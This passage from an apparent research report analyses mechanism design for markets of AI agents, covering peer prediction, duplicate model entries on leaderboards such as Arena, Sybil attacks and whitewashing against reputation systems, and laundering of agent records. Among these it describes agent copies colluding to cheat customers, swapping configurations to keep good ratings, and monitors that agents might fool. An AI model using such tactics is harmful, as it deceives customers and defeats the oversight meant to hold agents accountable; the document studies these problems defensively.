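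The same idea suits other lists with redundant entries. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) applies it to benchmarks that contain several versions of much the same task. In all these uses the weights divide attention or influence, which is a different problem from measuring evidence. Two separate thermometers that both read 21 degrees are at distance zero, so the method treats them as clones and the second reading adds no weight, even though it confirms the first. Conversely, a rumour from a single source may count three times if it appears as a joke, a chart and a technical argument.

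### Paying reporters for agreement

All of this assumes that the agents report what they found. An inspector who earns a flat fee may not bother to test the server, and Ada can't pay for accuracy if she never learns the truth. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays each reporter according to how well her report predicts another's. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, honest reporting is then an equilibrium if the reporters start from the same beliefs and their observations are related.

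Suppose again that half of all servers are faulty, and that Ben and Cleo each run a test that is right 80% of the time. If Ben's test shows a fault, Cleo's will show one with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

When Ben reports a fault, Ada therefore forecasts a 68% chance that Cleo will report one too. When he reports no fault, she forecasts 32%. She pays him

$10 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²),

where *q* is the probability that the forecast gave to what Cleo then reported. If Cleo is honest and Ben has found a fault, he expects $7.82 for reporting it and $6.53 for denying it.

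But if both skip the test and always report a fault, each gets $8.98 every time. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, noted that dishonest equilibria often pay more than the honest one, and designed a mechanism that mostly corrects this. Under their rules, the honest equilibrium pays more than any other in which everyone behaves alike, except those where everyone swaps the labels, saying "fault" for "no fault" and vice versa. Those pay the same as honesty, and they proved that no mechanism in a large class can do better.

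Two people have to find and trust each other before they can agree to skip the test, but copies follow the same rule without any agreement. Copies can also earn too much without cheating. If Ben and Cleo both send a copy of the same agent, and the copies read the same log and make the same mistakes, their reports always match. Each copy earns $8.98, more than an honest independent inspector can expect, and Ada learns no more than she would from one copy. Bara makes the same objection to newer schemes that reward any statistical dependence between reports, since copying also produces dependence.

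Known defences against collusion partly rely on the colluders having separate interests. According to *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014), if colluders must all follow the same strategy and cannot pay each other, a designer can always find payments that make honesty the only equilibrium. Copies that serve one principal don't need to pay each other, because all their earnings go to the same owner. The paper also describes payments that resist manipulation by one participant who reports under several identities. Colluders are harder to deal with when they pool their observations before reporting, as copies with a shared memory would. *It Takes Two* (2024), which applies peer prediction to checking work on blockchains, describes several difficulties in designing mechanisms for that case.

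Ada could compare each report only with reports from other principals. If she knows who owns which agent, this removes the single owner's incentive to coordinate. But two rival principals may still run copies of the same model, with the same blind spots.

### Many entries on one leaderboard

AI developers already gain from entering several versions of a model in the same ranking. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site fits a score to each model so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that users prefer one to the other. Developers can gain from duplicates even when the votes are independent, because the duplicates are among the models being judged and each has its own chance of a lucky score.

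Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had privately tested many variants of their models on a leaderboard and could publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the leaderboard's operators. One entry scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

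LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two scores have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher score is exploiting that noise. LMArena's objection to the paper's simulations is stronger. It points out that Singh and colleagues chose the amount of variation arbitrarily, and they give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

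New votes are a good way to correct lucky scores, because a variant that was lucky in private testing has no reason to be lucky again. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, but marks a score as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after the release. Arena doesn't specify how many are enough. New votes also don't remove a second advantage of entering several variants, which is access to more of users' questions. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They found that training on such data improved a model's results on a related test. They recommended a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

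Developers can also release their duplicates openly. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare this to buying more lottery tickets. If *n* developers have equally good models and one of them enters *k* copies, the chance that one of its copies comes first is

*k* / (*k* + *n* − 1).

If ten developers have equally good models and nine of them enter one each, the tenth can raise its chance of ranking first from 10% to 53% by entering ten copies instead of one. Arena's scores are close enough for copies to matter, since users preferred the top model to the 20th only 58% of the time. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models rose seven or more places when their developer added one copy.

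Hays and colleagues propose a rule that removes most of the gain from entering copies without having to detect them. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. If a model then scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the site lowers the higher score to match the other. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and, by luck, one scores 1069 and the other 1052. The developer's best score is 1069 if it ranked the lucky copy first, and 1052 otherwise. It cannot know in advance which copy will be lucky, so its best score is no higher on average than with one entry. A copy still slightly changes the competition for everyone else, but Hays and colleagues prove that any remaining gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes per pair of models.

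The rule gives developers a new reason to misreport. A developer may have a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could win the separate ranking of open models. If it ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model would also lower the open one's score, so it may prefer to rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each ranking, which makes ranking honestly the better choice. Some developers don't know which of their models is better, so they also suggest ignoring a developer's order wherever the votes already show a clear difference between two models.

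The site must know which developer each model belongs to. A developer that enters its second copy through another company does not have to rank the two copies against each other, and regains its extra chance of winning.

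## What can reputation do when new names are cheap?

Most of the mechanisms described so far settle one decision at a time. When participants deal with each other repeatedly, good conduct can also earn them better treatment later.

Economists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ada and Ben have agreed to swap goods by post. Each can cooperate by sending the goods or defect by keeping them. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both defect, each gets 0. Each gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so if they deal only once, both defect and gain nothing.

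If Ada and Ben expect to deal again, Ben can respond to a defection by defecting himself, so Ada may prefer to stay honest. In a large market they may never meet again, but a public record can also deter cheating, because Cleo can refuse to cooperate with Ada if the record shows that she cheated Ben. This works only if Ada still goes by the name she used when she cheated him.

### Newcomers pay their dues

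In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a market where players can change their names for free between rounds. In each round, the active players are paired at random, and each pair plays the game above. A fraction α of the players then leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives, so the average stay is 1/α rounds. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer. Players also occasionally defect by mistake when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse.

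If names were permanent, a simple convention would work: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the convention in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, when her partner defects against her. She is still in the market then with probability 1 − α, so her expected loss is 2(1 − α), and she doesn't benefit from cheating if this is at least 1. When new names are free, this convention fails because a cheater can return under a new name and be treated like any other newcomer.

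Renaming would not help a cheater if everyone stopped cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheated. In theory this threat keeps everyone honest, but a single mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick add that somebody would probably bring the system down for fun. Punishing for a limited period is no better in a large market, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

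One way to deter cheating when players can easily change names is to make newcomers earn good treatment. Veterans, the established players with clean records, cooperate with one another but may defect against newcomers. Newcomers cooperate with everyone. Suppose most partners are veterans and always defect against newcomers. A veteran who cheats gains 1 now but spoils her name, so she has to return as a newcomer. Her next partner then exploits her, and she gets −1 instead of 1. Cheating therefore gains her 1 now and loses her 2 in the next round, so she stays honest if she gives the next round at least half the weight of this one. In the model, that weight is 1 − α, the chance that she will still be playing.

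When the next round counts for more than half, veterans don't need to exploit every newcomer. The returning cheat may also meet another newcomer, in which case she misses only the extra 1 that she could have taken as a veteran. Allowing for this, and leaving mistakes aside, veterans in a large market must exploit newcomers a fraction

1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

of the time. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fraction is 58%. The average payoff per round is then

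1 − α/(2 − α) = 0.95,

compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. Each player loses about half a unit over an average stay of ten rounds.

Friedman and Resnick found similar customs in real markets. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send his card first.

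### Why no convention does much better

Mistreating newcomers who have done nothing wrong seems wasteful, but a community that did so only after rounds with a defection would rarely spare them. If 1,000 players each defect by mistake 1% of the time, fewer than one round in 20,000 passes without a defection.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better than dues-paying when the market is large, mistakes are rare but still occur, and α is below 0.3. In a large market, one more defection barely changes the overall level of defection, so whether one veteran cheated can't noticeably affect how newcomers are treated. Veterans must therefore always be better off than newcomers, by enough to stop them from cheating and starting again under a new name.

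Letting veterans exploit newcomers creates that difference with the smallest total loss. The newcomer loses 2 but the veteran gains 1, so the net loss is only 1. If newcomers were instead limited to small deals until they had built up a record, no one else would gain from what they gave up.

The loss is small when few players leave each round, but it rises from 5% to 14% if a quarter of them leave. If more than about 38% leave, the fraction in the formula exceeds 1, so players gain by cheating even if veterans exploit every newcomer. An operator who starts an agent for one job and then deletes it also gains by cheating, unless the agent's reputation record belongs to something that outlasts the agent.

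### Charging for names, or issuing one each

The market can replace dues with an entry fee for each name. If it shares the fees equally among the players, no value is lost, and a player who keeps her name gets back about what she paid. But the shares give people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and those who expect to leave early will not recover the fee.

The organiser can avoid these problems by keeping the money or giving it to charity, but the fee then weighs more heavily on the poor. Let α be 0.1, and let a dollar be worth one unit of payoff to a poor player and a hundredth of a unit to a rich one. A rich player who cheats gains 1 and has to buy a new name if she is still there in the next round, which happens 90% of the time. To deter her, the fee must be at least $111. A poor player can expect no more than 10 units from her whole stay, so she will not join. (A deposit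 that only cheats forfeit would be easier on honest players, but somebody has to decide who cheated.)

Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which an intermediary certifies one free name per person for each market or forum, and the owner cannot replace it. Players may still use ordinary names, but others defect against anyone who does, so everyone chooses a certified one. A cheater can no longer return as a newcomer, so the simple convention of punishing only cheaters works again.

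The intermediary can certify a name without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick describe a cryptographic method for this, called a blind signature, which works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. Ada writes her new name on a slip, seals it inside and signs the envelope. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper transfers its signature to the slip. Ada now has a certified name, and the intermediary knows only that she has one. She should wait a while before using it, or the intermediary could match the latest applicant with the latest name to appear.

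This protects Ada's privacy, but it doesn't solve Douceur's problem of recognising when two applications come from the same person. Friedman and Resnick assume that applicants have a verified true identity and are reluctant to lend it to others. For software, what counts as one applicant also depends on what the certificate is tied to.

### Whitewashers in an evolving population

Friedman and Resnick's players work out their best strategy. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005), strategies instead spread when they earn more than the average. One strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the partner did last. Another is whitewashing, which means always defecting and changing names after every interaction. With the payoffs above, whitewashers get 2 per round from tit-for-tat players, who get only 1 from each other,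 so whitewashing spreads. It spreads even if tit-for-tat players cooperate with strangers only some of the time, and fails to spread only if they never do.

Charging for new names can stop this. If there is a 90% chance of another round, tit-for-tat resists cheats when a name costs more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units, by the same calculation as for the rich player's entry fee. Between 1.11 and 2 units, a cheat still prefers buying a new name to keeping her old one, but she earns less than an honest player. Above 2 units, she earns more by keeping her old name.

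Feldman and Chuang also consider populations in which people rarely meet twice and rely on public scores. In each round, a donor can give up *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. A donor gets a good score for helping and a bad one for refusing. "Discriminators" help anyone with a good score, and help strangers with probability *p*. Sometimes others cannot see a discriminator's score, so they treat her as a stranger. Whitewashers never help and are always strangers.

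If half the players start with good scores, discriminators can win only if *p* is below one half, and often it must be much lower. Say that help costs 1 and is worth 5, 90% of the population are discriminators, their scores are visible half the time, and the game lasts ten rounds on average. Feldman and Chuang's formula then requires *p* to be below about 14%. Once the whitewashers have died out, the average payoff is

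*p*(*b* − *c*)/2,

so the community gets at most 14% of what it would get if everyone always helped.

This is far worse than the 5% loss under dues-paying, and much of the difference comes from how the two models keep records. A discriminator who refuses to help a suspicious stranger gets a bad score, and others may then refuse to help her. Under dues-paying, a veteran who exploits a newcomer keeps a clean record because the convention allows it. The limit of one half also depends on the starting scores. Discriminators can sometimes win with a higher *p* if everyone starts with a good score, but they always lose if everyone starts with a bad one.

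### Praise from invented customers

In both models, the records are accurate and participants are matched at random. On most rating sites, though, people choose their partners and report on their own deals. Cleo can therefore have a new name pay its dues to one of her old names and lose nothing, or she can post good ratings from a hundred customers she made up.

A site could try to counter this by analysing the whole pattern of praise and giving more weight to praise from well-regarded names. Such a reputation function computes scores from a graph, with a point for each name and an arrow from each name to every name it praises. The function is *symmetric* if a name's score depends only on its place in the graph and not on what it is called. It is *nontrivial* if it doesn't always give every name the same score. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that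 no symmetric, nontrivial reputation function is Sybil-proof.

The proof works by copying the whole graph. If the function is nontrivial, then in some graph one participant, say Ada, scores higher than another, say Cleo. Cleo invents a name for every participant, including a false Ada, and has these names praise one another exactly as the real ones do. The site now has two identical graphs. The false Ada has the same place in one as the real Ada has in the other, so a symmetric function must give them the same score, and Cleo controls a name that scores as high as Ada.

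This attack works on any symmetric function, however it weighs the arrows. That includes the basic form of PageRank, the formula Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. Hiding the formula doesn't prevent the attack, because Cleo only has to copy the pattern of praise.

### Starting from someone you trust

Ada can avoid the problem by computing scores starting from her own name. She knows which name is hers, so she can tell the two graphs apart. No arrow leads from her or anyone she trusts to the copied names, so she can give them all a score of zero.

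Cleo will therefore try to connect her false names to people Ada trusts. *Maximum flow* limits what she gains by this. Each arrow works like a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and Cleo's score is the most that could flow from Ada to her through all the pipes together. Suppose Ada would trust Ben with $50 and Dan with $40, while Ben would trust Cleo with $30 and Dan would trust her with $20. At most $30 can reach Cleo through Ben and $20 through Dan, so her score is $50. If she invents a thousand names that trust one another with millions, none of them can score more than $50, because every route from Ada to those names still passes through the pipes from Ben and Dan.

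To raise that limit, Cleo has to win more trust from real people. She may still be able to overtake a rival without false names, by withdrawing her praise for him.

Scores of this kind don't produce a single ranking that everyone shares. A site could keep one by starting from a few names it has checked, but then everyone has to accept its choice, and the owners of those names could vouch for false ones. Traupman says in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* that a reputation system can be Sybil-proof only if it is fully personalised, meaning that scores depend on who is asking. Like dues, full personalisation puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because a newcomer whom nobody knows also scores zero.

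### When every name can collect

Limiting each name's score is enough if Cleo wants to make one name look good, but not if a thousand names can each use a score of $50. This problem arises in file-sharing networks, where members' computers do work for one another without payment. An *accounting mechanism* tallies the work each member has done and received, and turns the tally into a score that determines who is served first. A member's score falls as she receives work, but she can avoid this by receiving the work under a false name.

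*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) shows that an accounting mechanism with four reasonable properties cannot be Sybil-proof.

- Names with no dealings do not affect anyone else's score.
- Scores don't change if the names of other members change.
- A favourable report from someone Ada has dealt with can raise a stranger's score.
- Nobody gains by misreporting her own dealings.

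Suppose Cleo has worked for Ada, so Ada gives some weight to her reports. Dan, whom Ada doesn't know, then works for Cleo. If Cleo reports this, Ada will do some work for Dan. Cleo can instead invent a name and make the same report about it. Ada sees the same graph with a different label on one point, so she must work for the invented name too. Seuken and Parkes concluded that Cleo gets this work without doing any in return and can repeat this forever.

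Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, object that the work Cleo first did for Ada must be counted against what she gains. One false name then brings her a limited amount of work in return for a limited amount of her own, which is a much weaker attack. To restore the theorem, they add the condition that a second report by Cleo does not lower the score of the first name she reported. Each of a thousand invented names can then collect as much as one would, while Cleo does no extra work, so the work she receives per hour of her own can grow without limit. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction.

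Seuken and Parkes's later version, *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014), had already counted the attacker's first work as a loss. It assumes instead that once Cleo has done enough work for Ada, Ada will work for any number of people who have worked for Cleo. In both repaired theorems, the gain is unlimited because Cleo can recommend more and more names without using up her credit.

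The 2014 paper's remedy is to let that credit run out. Each time Ada does an hour's work for someone because of Cleo's report, she takes an hour off the weight she gives to Cleo's reports. If Cleo has worked ten hours for Ada, invented names can get up to ten hours of work from Ada through Cleo's reports, but after that Ada gives those reports no weight until Cleo works for her again. The mechanism also ignores reports from anyone currently asking for work, so that nobody can raise her own score through what she reports.

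Cleo still gains, because her false names can use up her recommendations while her own score stays intact, and she can then collect work under her own name too. The mechanism could stop this by lowering her score whenever someone benefits from her report. But she would then lose by truthfully reporting that Dan had worked for her, so she would keep quiet and Dan would get no credit.

Seuken and Parkes proved that a mechanism with the first two properties in the list can do any two of the following, but not all three: make honest reporting safe, let a member pass trust on to even one other person, and remove every gain from false names. For example, giving everyone the same score makes honest reporting safe and false names useless, but it gives nobody a reason to work.

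Credit networks avoid the conflict by making people liable for the debts of those they recommend. If Ben vouches for Cleo, he has to pay for the work she receives and then recover the debt from her. Cleo gains nothing by inventing names, because she would have to pay for whatever they consumed. However, this requires people who already trust each other enough to take on such debts, and strangers' agents may have no such ties.

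### Limiting the gain

If some gain from false names is unavoidable, a designer can try to keep it small. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) calls a system *Sybil-tolerant* if the reputation an attacker gets from false names is at most a fixed multiple of what she earned through real contributions, however many names she invents.

One conjecture is that no reputation system can cover every kind of contribution, work without trusted parties and fully resist Sybils all at once. A trusted record keeper can check identities and judge any kind of work, but everyone has to trust it. Cryptographic proofs need no such authority, but, like the proportional reward rule, they suit measurable work such as storage or computation. Members' feedback on one another can cover any kind of contribution without an authority, but members can invent praise. The conjecture rests on a comparison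 of these approaches, not a proof.

MeritRank uses feedback but limits the damage false names can do. It builds on scores computed from *random walks*. Starting from a trusted name, the computer repeatedly moves to a random name that the current one has praised, and counts how often it visits each name. If Cleo divides her praise among a hundred false names, they share the visits that one would have received. But if she has each false name praise the next in a chain or a loop, a walk that reaches them could keep visiting them. As *Web3Recommend* (2023) explains, MeritRank prevents this by ending the walk with a fixed probability at each step.

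If that probability is 20%, a walk that reaches Cleo continues for an average of at most four more steps, so her false names can collect at most four visits per walk on average, whether she has ten names or ten million. If the probability is 50%, the limit is an average of one visit.

A higher stopping probability also makes honest people harder to notice. With a 20% chance of stopping at each step, about 26% of walks last six steps, so a good contributor six links from the start can still receive some visits. With a 50% chance, fewer than 2% last that long. Designers have to choose between reaching distant contributors and limiting false ones.

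Nasrulin and colleagues tested MeritRank on more than 150 weeks of interactions in MakerDAO, an organisation whose members govern a cryptocurrency lending system. Stopping walks early and applying a second discount based on how names are connected each gave high tolerance of Sybil attacks. Letting old feedback fade, which other reputation systems do to keep scores current, made the attacks more profitable.

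The guarantee limits scores, but that doesn't always limit what an attacker can get with them. Stannat and colleagues cite personalised PageRank, a random-walk method that starts from the person asking. Its scores never exceed 1, but an attacker with one false name can still get unlimited work from others by having its two names report that they did huge amounts of work for each other. So whether a tolerant score keeps losses small also depends on how members use it to decide whom to serve.

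MeritRank limits the reputation an attacker can gain through false names to a multiple of what the attacker has really contributed, and copies can increase that contribution. If Cleo runs fifty copies of a useful agent, the praise they earn for real jobs also raises the limit on the reputation her false names can gain.

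## What does a record say about an agent that was copied or changed?

Customers use a record to predict how an agent will behave and to punish misconduct by taking their business elsewhere after a bad report. A person's record serves both purposes, because whoever did the earlier work will also do the next job and lose customers if it goes badly. With software agents, a record can serve one purpose without the other.

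Changing an agent mainly makes its record less useful for predicting its behavior. Suppose an agent has completed 200 jobs without a failure. If it hasn't changed, a customer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1.5% of jobs. But if its operator replaced the model after the 190th job, only the last ten jobs are evidence about the new model, and at the same confidence they rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Customers can still punish the operator by taking their business elsewhere if the new model fails.

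Unlike changing an agent, copying it can make its record more informative. If ten unchanged copies complete 20 jobs each, all 200 jobs are evidence about one configuration and help predict what an eleventh copy will do. But a bad report about one copy may do the operator very little harm if she can delete that copy and carry on with the other nine.

### The case against reputations for agents

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation cannot govern agents built on language models. It lists eight conditions that a reputation system needs.

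- The entity with the reputation persists over time.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- The same entities deal with each other repeatedly.
- Both the entity and the community remember what happened.
- Other people can observe its behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
- It experiences a loss of reputation as costly.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others see the punishment and learn from it.

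Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and cannot be easily duplicated. They describe four features of language-model agents that break these conditions. An agent has no fixed boundary, because an operator can replace any part of its configuration. It has no consistent character, because a new prompt can switch its persona and an ordinary conversation can make it drift. Its memory is detachable, because its weights stay the same while it works and an operator can erase or edit its stored notes. It isn't unique, because millions of instances of one model can run at once. An agent may express remorse if somebody writes into its context that it has been punished, but it loses the lesson when the context resets.

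These features allow three kinds of laundering. In *config-swap laundering*, an operator changes the model, prompt or tools but keeps the account and its good record. Cloud providers do this routinely when they update a model, usually without intending to deceive. *Clean-slate laundering* is another term for whitewashing. In *fork laundering*, somebody clones a trusted agent, for instance by training an imitation on its answers, and modifies the clone. The clone has no record of its own, so this works only on customers who trust it because it resembles the original.

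An agent can also earn an excellent record in a few hours through thousands of small, honest transactions, and then cheat in one large one. Existing registries do little to stop any of this. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, lets operators replace the software behind an agent and keep its ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports widespread manipulation of ratings under the standard through false names.

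Hu and colleagues cite experiments with mixed results. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, language models reacted to the wording of their prompts and didn't develop stable strategies from experience. Updates to commercial models measurably changed their behaviour but left their old reputations in place. However, a reputation system called RepuNet worked for a group of language-model agents. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the experiment's conditions, since the agents kept the same identities and configurations and nobody tried to manipulate the ratings. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) also cites studies in which gossip and filtering out bad partners kept cooperation stable despite incomplete information and noisy feedback. Reputation can apparently work among such agents while they stay the same, but RepuNet's success doesn't show whether it would work in a market where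 operators keep replacing the models.

### Does anyone have to suffer?

A firm can keep its reputation for a century while its staff, products and buildings all change. Hu and colleagues reply that a firm's reputation ultimately rests on people, because shareholders lose money and employees lose jobs when it falls. But if an agent has an owner, that owner also loses income when customers abandon the agent after a bad report, whether or not the agent remembers what it did.

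Hu and colleagues accept that punishing the operator works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of the chain takes the blame for decisions she hardly controlled. It fails completely if an agent has no owner, for example because someone abandoned it while it was running or it earns enough to pay for its own computing. They believe the market is moving this way. This forecast may be right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the claim that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents.

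Deterrence doesn't seem to need a body either. In *Modelling Shared Identity and Reputation in Cooperation Systems*, Bedewi (2021) simulated 100 agents that could only compare reputations, decide whether to help one another and copy the rules of more successful agents. When each had its own reputation, they cooperated more than 90% of the time. The agents felt nothing, but rules that led to a bad reputation earned less, so fewer agents copied them. Each agent still needed a lasting label that connected it to its past actions, so the simulation weakens the argument about suffering much more than the argument about persistence.

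Some of the supporting theory is also weaker than Hu and colleagues suggest. They cite Friedman and Resnick as proving that cooperation collapses when participants can freely take new names, but dues-paying preserves most of that cooperation. Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result covers only reputation functions that treat all names alike.

Hu and colleagues also answer the objection that models are becoming safer and more stable. They say that good behaviour is a property of one configuration, which an operator can still replace. Models that keep learning after release might remember being punished, but their behaviour would also keep shifting, which would make old records less useful.

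Hu and colleagues propose constraining agents beforehand instead of rating them afterwards. A cryptographic link would tie an agent's identity to its configuration, and any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Software would monitor the agent and restrict or stop it if its behavior departed from its declared specification. They don't claim to have a finished design. They have not settled how small a change should trigger a new evaluation, and they expect an arms race between monitors and the agents that try to fool them.

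Such constraints work best against misconduct that a rule can describe in advance, such as sending a customer's money to the wrong account. They help less when a customer wants to know whether an agent gives good legal advice, because bad advice can comply with every declared rule. That customer would still want to know how the agent's earlier clients fared. The proposal itself keeps a role for reputation, since it involves resetting reputations.

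### Selling a good name

If punishment falls on the operator, an agent's record works much like a firm's name, which the owner can sell. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name and whose customers cannot see when a firm changes hands. In this model, there is always an active market for names.

The market for accounts gives an operator a reason to treat customers well even if she plans to shut down her agent next week, because a bad report lowers the price she can get for the account. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) found that when names can be sold, owners about to retire have as strong an incentive to work hard as young owners.

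The same market makes names less useful for prediction. In the 1999 model, there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. A good seller can build a reputation through her own work and a bad one can't, so the bad one has a reason to buy a name. An operator who quietly puts a cheaper model behind a well-rated account affects customers in the same way as an unseen sale, because the quality they get may change while the name stays the same.

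The working-paper version of *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* warns that making every change public can cause the market for reputations to collapse. Owners who are about to leave would then lose their reason to behave well.

Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, reach a more hopeful result. They model the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where patients can see that a new doctor has arrived. Privately insured patients are worth more to a doctor because their insurance pays higher fees. A bad doctor who buys a practice full of these patients loses many of them after treating them, whereas a good doctor keeps them. Good doctors are therefore willing to pay more for such practices, and in equilibrium they buy them. Patients can then reasonably assume that the new doctor is as good as the old one.

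In this model, though, a practice's reputation is what its own patients have experienced, and nobody else knows it. An agent with a steady group of returning customers is in a similar position. A public rating that attracts strangers is more like the names in Tadelis's models.

Other economists doubt that trade in names does much good. Filipovich (2000) studied several economies with imperfectly informed buyers and found that trade in names did not improve the outcome and could make it worse. In Marvel and Ye's *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008), high-quality sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademark when they retire, but the trade may lower what their reputation earns them before then.

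A market could give less weight to an agent's old record after its model changes. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a version change should make earlier evidence expire and require a new validation. In the example of the 200 jobs, the customer would then see only the ten done by the new model.

Wiping an agent's record at each update keeps the record useful for prediction but weakens the operator's incentives. An operator who knows that the next update will wipe her agent's record has less reason to protect it before then, and she may put off a useful repair because it would make her a newcomer again. If bad reports expire too, she can clear them with a trivial update. A market could avoid these problems by keeping one record of how the current version has performed and another of how the operator has treated customers across all versions. To do so, it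 would need to know which versions have the same operator.

### Ten copies and one record

A record deters cheating if the future business it brings is worth more than the gain from cheating. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli point out in *Tempting the Agent* (2026) that a better record raises both. Customers give a well-regarded agent more work, so it has more to lose, but they also entrust it with more that it could steal.

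In the base case of the numerical tests, an agent can steal 70% of the money it handles or earn a 6% fee by being honest. If it handles $1,000 per period, it can steal $700 once or earn $60 every period. The following calculation assumes that its record hardly changes from one period to the next and ignores what it could earn after starting again. If the agent gives each period 95% of the weight of the one before, its honest fees are worth $60/0.05 = $1,200, so it stays honest. With a weight of 90%, they are worth $600, so it steals.

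Doubling the money that the agent handles doubles both what it could gain by stealing and what it could earn by staying honest. The patient agent then has even more reason to be honest, and the impatient one has even more to gain by stealing. With these figures, the dividing line is a weight of about 91%, and a growing reputation makes cheating more tempting for an agent below it.

Gatta and colleagues also compare two outcomes for an agent that cheats. It either keeps its account and long history with a lower score, or has to start again from almost nothing. The agent loses less future income if it keeps its account, so in their simulations cheating was generally profitable in more situations when it could do so. A market therefore deters cheating more by cancelling the cheat's record than by adding one bad review to it.

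Their model has a single agent. Copies can change the comparison, as an example invented for this report shows. Suppose an agent's record is worth 50 in future business, and one act of cheating gains 10. Cheating would lose the agent a net 40, so the record deters it. It can't make up the loss by cheating ten customers in a row, because the second will hear about the first.

If the operator runs ten copies under the same record and they all cheat on the same afternoon, before any customer has time to complain, they gain 100. Whether the record still deters her depends on how much it is worth to her when she runs ten copies.

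If future demand can keep all ten copies busy, the record may be worth 500, and cheating is as unattractive as before. If there is only enough demand for one copy, the record is still worth 50, and the operator gains a net 50 by cheating. In general, if there will be enough work for *D* copies, then *n* copies gain 10*n* by cheating together and lose future business worth at most 50*D*. The record stops deterring the operator once *n* is more than 5*D*.

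The operator needs ten customers at the same time for this, even though there won't be enough work for ten copies later. She could find them during a brief rush or attract them with a discount. Her copies could then finish in one afternoon what would have taken a single agent months, since it would have had to serve those customers one after another.

A deposit for each running copy can restore deterrence, because the amount at risk then grows with the number of copies. When there is only enough demand for one copy, ten copies that each deposit slightly more than 5 have more to lose than the 100 they could gain. But deposits also make honest work less profitable, since the operator could have used the money elsewhere. In the simplest version of Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger deposit never makes unprofitable cheating profitable. They assume that locking up the deposit always costs less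 than the agent earns in fees. If it cost more, a larger deposit could encourage cheating.

### Who inherits the record?

So far the ten copies have shared one record. A market could instead give the record to only one of them, or give each its own. The choice matters most when the copies become forks, because the original's record then describes some of them better than others.

If only one branch keeps the record, the operator can't multiply her good standing by making copies, and each new branch has to earn trust as a newcomer. This wastes information that would help customers predict what an unchanged copy will do, since they already know a lot about how it behaves. The record can also mislead customers, because the operator may leave it with the branch she has changed most. And if someone later discovers that the original cheated a customer before the fork, the bad mark goes only to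 the branch that kept the record, even though the others have the same past.

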